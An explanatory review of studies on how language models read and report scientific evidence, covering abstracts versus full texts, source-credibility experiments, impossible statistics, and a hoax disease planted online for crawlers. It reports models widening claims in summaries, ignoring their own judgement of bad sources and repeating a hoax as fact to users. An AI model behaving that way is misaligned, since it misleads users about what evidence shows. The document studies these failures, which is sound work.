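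This makes sense, since authors usually mention the small sample and other possible explanations in the discussion. Thelwall also cites a study of Spanish business journals in which hedging words such as "might" were more common in the discussion than in the conclusion. That study didn't rely on GPT-OSS 120B, so it provides some independent support.

The evidence is still thin, because all the scores come from one model and all the articles from one publisher. Thelwall didn't compare the scores with human ratings, arguing that a language model's interpretation of the wording is what matters because a language model will pass the finding on. That is a fair reason to use a model as the judge, but not to use only one.

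More importantly, Thelwall never tested a model that had only the abstract. GPT-OSS 120B saw the whole article each time, so the discussion could have affected its score for the abstract. A direct test would give the abstract to one copy of a model and the full text to another, ask both how certain the finding is, and compare the answers. Without such a test, the claim that seeing only the abstract makes models overconfident is a plausible prediction.

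An abstract can also mislead in cautious language. Researchers call it spin when a report makes a result look better than the data justify, for instance by putting a favourable comparison first and leaving out the planned one. A trial report on the stimulant methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease had a similar effect, whatever its authors intended. They wrote that fatigue fell significantly in the group taking the drug but not in the placebo group. A later review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, compared the two groups with each other and found no difference.

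Both statements can be correct. Suppose fatigue scores fall by 6 points with the drug and by 4 with the placebo, and each figure has a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of 2.9. A result conventionally counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so only the 6-point drop is significant. But the difference between the groups is only 2 points, with a standard error of 4.1, which is far from significant. When researchers gave 24 language models the study and asked whether the drug reduced fatigue more than placebo, none answered correctly.

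### When the full text helps a model

If abstracts leave out so much, giving models the full text should improve their answers. Three tests of this got three different results.

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, used language models to describe what each of 19,293 human genes does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the abstracts of papers about each gene and kept a finding only if a direct experiment supported it. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a description from those findings without seeing the abstracts.

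Di Bernardo and Cheeseman reran the reading step with full texts instead of abstracts on a deliberately difficult set of 100 genes. For the 76 genes that got a proper description both ways, the number of findings rose from 925 to 1,075, or 16.2%, and the reading step used about 15 times as many tokens. A third model, from a different developer, compared the descriptions and rated the full-text version better 20 times, the abstract-only version better 24 times, and the two equal 33 times. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for this task.

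That is probably right for their purpose, but the test has two weaknesses. The "full text" condition included the full text of only about 46% of the cited papers, because they could not get the rest. The final descriptions are also short, with about five supported claims in each one from the chosen pair of models. The full texts added about two findings per gene to an average of twelve, and most of these extra findings may never have reached the text that the judge compared.

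They also argue that relying on abstracts makes the descriptions less complete but not less accurate, because their checks flag any statement that goes beyond the source. The checks can catch claims that go beyond the abstract, but if the abstract exaggerates the paper, a description that repeats the exaggeration passes. The descriptions are also unhedged by design, with open questions stored in a separate field, so anyone who copies only the description loses the uncertainty.

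Full text helped much more when the task was to find the paper behind a specific claim. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) took 1,656 short statements from a database about *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba that biologists use to study cell movement and development. Human curators had written each statement and cited a paper for it, and the search software had to find that paper among 20,447 papers.

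A language model first labelled how well each cited abstract supported its statement. Of 1,857 pairs of statement and paper, the abstract supported the statement's details in 44%, supported only its core in 35%, and was insufficient in 21%. More than half of these correct citations therefore could not be fully confirmed from the abstracts alone.

The software first collects 1,000 candidate papers and then ranks them. Each search scores 1 if the cited paper comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. The ranking score in the table is the average over all searches. The figures cover statements for which the researchers had at least one cited paper as a PDF.

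| What the abstract supports | Cited paper among the candidates, abstracts only | Cited paper among the candidates, with full text | Ranking score, abstracts only | Ranking score, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The details | 99% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Only the core | 99% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Not enough | 78% | 97% | 0.16 | 0.39 |

One of the statements is that amoebas lacking the gene *gefE* are less sensitive to a signalling substance called DIF. The cited paper's abstract is broad and doesn't mention this result. The paper ranked 54th when the search used only abstracts and first when it used full texts. Statements with insufficient abstracts were still the hardest, because full texts also add thousands of passages that only look relevant. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the curators' citations aren't perfect, and some searches may have failed because a citation doesn't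 fit its statement.

The third test, which included the methylphenidate trial, asked models to draw conclusions from medical studies. Its questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models received the studies behind each review's conclusion and had to say whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the evidence was insufficient or too uncertain. The researchers ran the test once with full texts where available and once with abstracts only.

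The strongest models usually did better with full texts than with abstracts. DeepSeek R1, for example, gained 4.8 percentage points. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, scored 24.8 points higher with them. Length is probably the reason, because a weak model can lose track of a long article and fail to give a usable answer.

In the same test, models on average answered 50% of questions correctly when all the sources were abstracts and 30% when all were full texts. DeepSeek V3 did best, at 77%, on questions with a mixture of the two. But these were different sets of questions, and the ones with full texts may have been harder. The runs that gave the same questions with and without full texts are better evidence of how full texts affect accuracy.

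A model that has the full text may also fail to use the qualifications in it. One question was whether daily testing in schools led to more or fewer COVID-19 infections than sending exposed pupils home. Cochrane's reviewers judged the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the margin of error was wide. The full article was freely available, yet no model gave the right answer. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem.

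These models are now old, and newer ones probably don't share some of their difficulties with long texts. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. They found that trouble finding facts in the middle of long texts had largely disappeared. So today's models would probably get more from full texts than the Cochrane test suggests, at least if they can find the relevant passage and recognise that it matters.

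The three results differ largely because the tasks need different parts of a paper. A gene's function is usually a main finding of several papers, so if one abstract leaves it out, another may well include it. One mutant's response to one substance may appear in only one paragraph of one paper, so other abstracts won't include it. To judge a treatment, a model needs the numbers and the flaws in how researchers obtained them, which are mostly in the full text, but it also has to weigh them correctly. A model could learn from the plant extract trial's abstract which outcome the trial measured, but not what happened to the 19 dropouts.

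### Summaries that widen the claim

A model can also add confidence of its own when it summarises a text. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

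- It drops the limits on who or what the result applies to, so that a finding about the patients in a trial becomes a finding about patients in general.
- It moves from the past tense to the present. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "was effective in this study" becoming "is effective".
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

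A conclusion with any of these features counted as generalised. One original text reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses and the 26 weeks.

The clearest comparison uses the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries had one. The simple prompt asked for a summary, the step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the task in stages, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

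| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Of the models that got all three prompts, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote broader summaries when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

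The paper describes summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. That overstates the difference, since 89 is only about four and a half times 20. The 39 is an odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the two frequencies only when the outcome is rare.

The finding that six of the ten models overgeneralise also depends on a narrow margin. ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalised summaries out of 100, is among the six because its difference from the originals is just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40, narrowly misses significance (p = 0.064) and is among the models that Peters and Chin-Yee recommend. The university's headline then changes a past-tense finding about six of ten models into a present-tense claim about "most leading chatbots", which is the kind of change that Peters and Chin-Yee count as a generalisation.

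A generalised conclusion can be correct. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had one, and if a drug works, saying so in the present tense isn't misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee tested attribution. They measured whether the summary kept to the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The test is strict, but a user who asks for a summary of a paper presumably wants the paper's claim and not a broader one.

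Human experts did better on the same material. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists describe new research for doctors. The specialists' summaries had about as many generalised conclusions as the articles, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. The models had the full articles, so missing text can't explain the difference. University press officers might not have done as well as the specialists.

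It is unclear how far this applies to current models, because Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025 and findings of this kind go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou retested 50 such findings, and by September 2026, 22 had largely disappeared, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Those that disappeared were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgment. The tendency to write broad, confident summaries looks more like a preference, perhaps one that models acquire because the people who rate their answers like such summaries. That is a reason to expect some of the effect to remain, but the percentages in the table don't show how large it is now.

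### What models say about preprints

None of these studies tests whether a model treats a preprint differently because it is a preprint. A project at ASAPbio, which promotes preprints in biology, comes closer. According to Suber, who writes on open access to research, six ASAPbio fellows asked four language models to describe the strengths and weaknesses of preprints. They also gave the models six preprints and their peer-reviewed versions to compare for quality and rigour, but had not analysed those answers when Suber wrote. ASAPbio has published the models' responses, the list of pairs and the scoring rubric in *Data Supplement for Interim Findings from an Investigation into LLM Responses* (2026).

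Six pairs can reveal only a large difference. If they resemble the bioRxiv papers, the main claim will have changed substantially in perhaps one of them, so a model that rates both versions alike may well be right. A model's general statements about preprints are also poor evidence of how it uses them. It can write that preprints need caution, because that advice is common on the web, and then present a preprint's finding as settled in its next answer.

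Suber raises the more important question of whether models give preprints and reviewed articles on the same topic equal weight when they answer a research question. Comparing real preprints with real articles can't answer this, because the text differs as well as the label. Researchers would have to show a model the same claim twice, once labeled as a preprint and once as a journal article, and see whether its answer changes.

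## Experiments with conflicting and fabricated sources

Searches of arXiv found no experiment that changes only whether a claim is labeled as coming from a preprint or a journal. The searches didn't cover the medical literature, where such an experiment may exist. Researchers have run similar experiments with other sources, such as newspapers, government agencies, forums and colleagues. These experiments show how much a source's name changes a model's answer, and whether models check what a source reports.

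### Two records that disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) started with 373 records of invented people, companies, buildings and events, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. They changed one detail at a time, for example by raising or lowering a budget by up to 20%, to create 7,440 pairs of equally plausible records that disagreed on one point. Both records in a pair were plain tables, so differences in writing quality could not affect which one a model preferred.

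A model saw both tables, a question about the disputed detail, and the two conflicting values as options A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its answer and rescaled them to add up to 1. Then they asked again with a source named above each table. The sources were invented too: local newspapers, government agencies such as a civil registry, people with ordinary names, and social media handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. Source preference, the shift in a model's answer due to the sources' names, is

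*SP* = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives value A a probability of 55% when the tables have no sources, and 70% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry over the user is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to choose A regardless of source. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because many models favour an option for its position.

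The study tested 13 open-weight models from four families. All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall favoured government most, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above individuals. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

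The ranking is reasonable for facts such as dates of birth, for which a civil registry is presumably more reliable than a stranger online. Choosing a value at all was less reasonable, since nothing in the tables showed which one was right. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. The three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of at most 1.3%, and the highest figure for any model was 59%.

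They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 it reversed a significant preference. So asking models about preprints, as ASAPbio did, may not reveal how the models use them.

### Repetition against authority

Next, Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against social media users, whose answer they repeated or attributed in different ways.

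| Social media evidence against one government table | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points |
| One table credited to two different users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

In both settings with two tables, every model ended up favouring the social media answer. A user who posts the same table twice adds no evidence, just as the ten reposts of the plant extract story added none, whereas a second user might have checked the fact independently. But a second copy of the text moved the models' answers by 30 points, and a second name by only 6.

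If this carries over from tables to web pages, a search that returns three reposts of a health blog and one journal article could lead a model to use the blog's figure. Schuster and colleagues told models to consider each source's credibility and disregard repetition, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model worked much better.

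The models came from older families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 and had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning. A newer model that reasons first might detect that two tables are identical.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

For the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test), Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write whole documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and an unattributed rant. In one example, the encyclopedia gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave every document a web address and mixed in irrelevant pages to imitate a web search. The prompt told the models to disregard untrustworthy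 sources.

The test has three tasks:

- Ignoring a dubious source. The only relevant page is fan fiction, a 4chan post or the rant, and the model should answer "I don't know".
- Resolving a contradiction. A reliable and an unreliable page give slightly different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one.
- Filtering a summary. Each page contains a fact that the other lacks, and the model should leave out the unreliable page's fact.

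The table gives the error rates when the unreliable page came from 4chan and the reliable page, if any, came from the *New York Times*. In the middle column, "I don't know" counts as an error.

| Model | 4chan page only | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 7% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 4% | 30% |
| o3 | 99% | 3% | 54% |

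OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the newspaper's number over 4chan's, but when it had only the 4chan page, it gave that page's number 99% of the time. So it responded to source quality when comparing two pages, but didn't treat a bad source as a reason not to answer.

All the models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro once wrote that a Reuters article was more trustworthy than one from an unknown site, but still answered "I don't know" because the two disagreed. In another case, it noted in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, then wrote a summary that named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" found only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models don't consistently act on their own judgements of sources.

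A model can be marked wrong without having been fooled. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used pairs of real news articles, to which they added a contradictory trivial detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24% on 150 of these pairs, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it seldom gave the unreliable site's version. The scoring for the first task also counts any answer as a failure, even a useful one such as "one anonymous post puts it at $9.5 billion."

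These models date from 2025 or earlier. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran a later test on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. They asked each model for a number with a known answer, told it that a news site gave a different number, and asked again. They used 132 news sites that varied in popularity and reliability, and took the reliability scores from a composite of published ratings.

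A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more for a reliable site. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared cases with the same question and the same number but different sites. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51 to 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. GPT-5 kept its answer in 92% of the cases where it was right and the site was wrong, more than any other model, but it was no better than the others at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. A site's popularity affected the models' answers about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny.

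Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How much a model changed its answer correlated at 0.46 with its own rating of the site, but at only 0.09 with the site's actual reliability. The models therefore misjudged many sites and only partly used their own judgements.

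The models Schuster and colleagues tested reacted clearly to the difference between a government agency and a social media user, but the models in this test hardly reacted to the difference between good and bad news sites. One reason may be that the sites were all of one type. Another may be that the models saw one source at a time, as o3 did when it repeated material from 4chan. A chatbot asked about a single preprint is in the same position. Models released since GPT-5 may do better, but neither test includes them.

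### Impossible statistics

A false number is harder to catch in a competent-looking analysis than in a forum post. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read an invented workplace chat in which four sources discussed a figure, then gave its own estimate. The figure was the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or how common a disease is.

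Pradhan and Goley presented the claim of one source, an analyst, in six ways:

1. the estimate alone
2. the estimate with a suitable method
3. a suitable method and valid statistics
4. a suitable method and impossible statistics
5. an unsuitable method described in technical jargon
6. an unsuitable method with statistics about how well it fits

In the customer example, the analyst studied 2,400 customers, found that 75% stayed, and gave a 95% confidence interval (a margin of error) from 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 customers, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst would have needed about 8 million customers to get an interval as narrow as the one reported.

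The advertising example has a p-value of 0.00003 from a test on 14 regions, seven with the campaign and seven without. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The disease example has a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater readings and clinical cases. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such noisy data at about 0.75, but they also cite published values of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is better described as very implausible than as impossible.

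They measured the model's reliance on the analyst with the index

(*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the other sources that took a side. An index of 0 means that the model went with the others, and 1 that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one run, the others said about 82% and the analyst 49%, with an interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that this "seems unrealistically precise for retention data", and then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55%. That is an index of 0.82 to 0.91.

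When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable method made the models rely on the analyst much more, and adding valid statistics increased their reliance further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase. For example, if the method alone gave a reliance index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.55. Impossible statistics should not increase reliance at all, and arguably should reduce it, since they suggest a serious mistake or fabrication. An unsuitable method described in technical jargon had almost no effect, so the models did discount some bad analyses.

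Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. All six identified the problem with the confidence interval in at least 95% of reviews, but none identified the impossible p-value in more than 23%. They could therefore hardly have discounted that p-value in the chat.

The 74% pools the three subjects, whose results differ greatly. The next table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where 25% would be an equal share. This share is an average over all the ways the sources could agree or disagree, so it isn't directly comparable with the 74%.

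| Model | Names the interval problem in isolation | Analyst's share, customers: no / impossible / valid statistics | Names the correlation problem in isolation | Analyst's share, disease: no / implausible / valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60 / 60 / 72% | 96% | 74 / 84 / 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44 / 44 / 66% | 97% | 76 / 88 / 84% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 35 / 43 / 48% | 84% | 51 / 68 / 62% |
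| Qwen 32B | 95% | 33 / 40 / 44% | 93% | 55 / 65 / 63% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 35 / 51 / 65% | 75% | 74 / 95 / 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45 / 46 / 62% | 20% | 61 / 76 / 69% |

In the customer example, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost the same influence with impossible statistics as with none, so the false interval neither helped nor hurt the analyst. In the disease example, all six models gave the analyst more influence with the implausible correlation than with the valid one, though five of them usually objected to the implausible one when shown it on its own. This is the best evidence that models can recognise a bad number and still rely on it.

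The isolation results may overstate how well the models recognise bad numbers. When asked for a review, every model criticised every message, including the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley count how often a model named the planted flaw, but not how often it would have made the same objection to a sound figure.

Pradhan and Goley also asked the models which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76 to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 7 to 36% of the time when the analyst made a bare claim. The analyst's influence therefore wasn't only due to a precise number pulling the estimate towards it. In the five models whose reasoning was visible, 12 to 29% of the reasoning in the customer example questioned the interval, but the models still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those cases.

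### Why warnings mostly produced general doubt

If models can find the flaw when asked for a review, an instruction to check the statistics might be enough. Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. The first was to think critically about all sources, which made little difference. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the exact checks needed, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. The table shows the reliance index when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

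| Model | Impossible statistics: no warning / verify / checklist | Valid statistics: no warning / verify / checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.55 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.46 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.55 / 0.81 |
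| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce blanket scepticism. This fits the results for the instruction to verify, which reduced reliance on valid statistics in every model, but it fits the checklist results less well. With the checklist, the gap in reliance between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models. In GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28, while reliance on valid statistics fell by only 0.04. This shows a fair amount of discernment, but whoever writes such a checklist has to know in advance which errors to expect.

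A warning such as "Some of these statistics may be wrong" produces general doubt because a model can comply by relying less on every source that gives statistics, without checking any of them. To doubt selectively, the model has to calculate how wide this particular interval should be, compare that with the reported one, and adjust the weight it gives the analyst accordingly.

Pradhan and Goley also used probes to look for information about the statistics in the activations of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on them to test whether they carry a certain piece of information. The researchers trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by picking up the vocabulary of one example. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above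 a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the chat, probes for a suitable method scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while probes for valid statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's message alone, probes for valid statistics averaged 0.87 and 0.88. So the activations in the chat reflected whether the text sounded like a proper analysis, but apparently not whether its numbers were possible. If so, a warning can do little unless the model works out in its reasoning whether the numbers are possible.

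Pradhan and Goley found further support for this when they added noise to Qwen's internal representation of the analyst's message and then restored the original one layer at a time. The estimate recovered in almost the same way whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

The averages for the message alone somewhat overstate the probes' success, because they count a probe as successful even if it gets every example backwards. Probes trained on the disease example got every case backwards in the customer example. This suggests that the models had separate signals for different kinds of bad number rather than a general one for "impossible". The results also don't rule out a weaker signal or one in another form, and nobody has run the probes on the Claude models or GPT-5.4, which partly discounted the false interval.

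### A real trial with the wrong result

All of these sources were invented, but *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) used real papers on 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Of these trials, 58.4% had met their main goal. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to label each trial positive or negative.

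The models were right 96 to 97% of the time with the title and abstract, 79 to 88% with the title alone, and 63 to 67% with only the DOI. Always answering "positive" would have scored 58%, so the DOI alone helped the models a little, perhaps because they remembered some trials.

Windisch then edited the abstracts to reverse the main result and left almost everything else unchanged. The models gave the reversed answer 96 to 99% of the time. Adding the original DOI to the false abstract made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 stayed at 99%, Gemini went from 98 to 97%, and Claude went from 96 to 95%. One percentage point is two or three trials, so these declines could easily be due to chance.

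This result is good for users who want a model to stick to the text it has been given, but it is a problem when that text is a corrupted copy. If a repost or conversion error turns "did not improve survival" into "improved survival", these models would probably report the false result, even with the real paper's DOI beside it. In Windisch's test, the models couldn't look up the DOI and were allowed only a one-word answer. The test therefore can't show whether a model with web access would notice the mismatch, or whether a model that remembered the trial would have warned the user if longer answers had been allowed.

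### Restricting searches to approved sites

If models choose poorly between sources, developers can restrict which sources they search. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Online Search LLMs With and Without Whitelisting for Evidence-Based Neurology*, tested this on three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, using a validated set of 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Each model answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with access to only the academy's site and neurology.org. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which condition they came from.

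The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for Sonar, the basic model, from 80% to 88% for Sonar-Pro, and from 81% to 89% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. OpenEvidence, a search tool made for medical literature, scored 82%. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, the odds of a higher rating were about half as large. (These figures are from the preprint, which a journal has since published under a slightly different title.)

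The test conditions favoured the restriction, because the questions came from the academy's guidelines and one of the two approved sites belonged to the academy. Most users can't name the site that has their answer. A restriction could also exclude the only study of a new question. Because the restriction approves websites rather than individual papers, it doesn't help a model judge an abstract or a retracted article on an approved site. The best model still gave an incorrect or inaccurate answer 11% of the time.

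### Journal names and arXiv addresses

Two studies come closer to the missing experiment on preprints. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between two research articles with the same content but different journal or conference names. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the articles were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision. The models therefore considered both a journal's fame and its fit with the topic.

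A journal's fame also affects how models rate researchers. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that publishing in *Nature* instead of a peripheral journal affected these ratings 5.7 times as much as the researchers' institutions did. But the ratings don't show how much a model would trust a particular claim.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web for papers. These included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When results met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list, all 12 models chose those from arXiv 16 to 34 percentage points more often than those from an average site. The figures were lower for two large journal platforms, at −1 to 18 points for ScienceDirect and 6 to 25 for Springer. The models chose results from Reddit 21 to 38 points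 less often than those from an average site.

This doesn't show that models trust preprints more than journal articles. The example requests are about machine learning, where researchers routinely post their papers on arXiv, including papers that a conference has already accepted. The models were also choosing between different papers. In a stricter test, Song and colleagues kept the text fixed and swapped the web addresses of a favoured and an unfavoured site. Models chose the same paper 9 to 21 points more often when it had the favoured address. The address therefore has its own effect, but the test used favoured and unfavoured sites of any kind and didn't specifically compare preprint servers with journals.

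At least in this field, models show no sign of avoiding papers because they are on a preprint server. They might still react to an explicit "not peer reviewed" label, which, unlike an arXiv address, gives the paper's review status. Choosing a paper to show a user is also different from deciding how confidently to report its findings.

To test the label's effect directly, researchers should ask the model how likely the claim is to be true, giving it only the abstract in one condition and the full methods and data in another. If the model weighs evidence well, the label should matter less in the second condition, as it did for the reader of the plant extract trial. If the label changed the model's answer equally in both conditions, the model would be reacting to the label without using the methods.

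## Hoax, misscanned and retracted papers in chatbot answers

The bad sources in those experiments existed only in a prompt. A hoax about a skin disease, a misread page from 1959 and thousands of retracted papers have all been on the open web, where a chatbot's search could find them and developers could collect them as training data. These cases show that bad text reaches users, but they provide much less evidence about how or how often this happens.

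### A disease invented for a lecture

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text gets from the web into a language model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes how she invented a disease, created a fictitious researcher at a fictitious university, and mentioned the disease in a few places she expected web crawlers to visit. The disease, which she called bixonimania, supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens.

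The first blog post appeared on Medium on March 16, 2024, and two preprints on Preprints.org followed. Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, report that about 1 in 90,000 people have the disease and that a program can detect it from photographs with 92% accuracy. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light increased pigmentation around the eyes by 15%. The lead author's first and last names mean "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

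A careful reader would have recognised the trial report as a hoax from its methods section, which describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals". The report lists its funders as the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Other signs take some knowledge to spot. The report calls light of 500 to 700 nanometres blue, but that range is mostly green to red. It includes skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. The exposed group starts with an average self-rating of 7 out of 10 and gains 3 points, so nearly everyone in it must have ended at the maximum.

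Almost none of this is in the abstract, which lists fifty participants, a control group and two small p-values. Only the wavelengths, the skin types and the "r-BS design" in the title look odd. A model with only the abstract would have had little to distinguish the hoax from a real trial, while the full text contains three statements that the participants are made up.

Chatbots began to mention bixonimania in April 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, which cites a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelids discoloured by blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström only described symptoms, the chatbot first suggested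 conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

The hoax then got into a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe cases spent more time on screens. In discussing this, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the trial under its full title. A model that read their article would have found the claim in a reviewed paper about real patients, without any of the jokes, even though the paper added no evidence that the disease existed.

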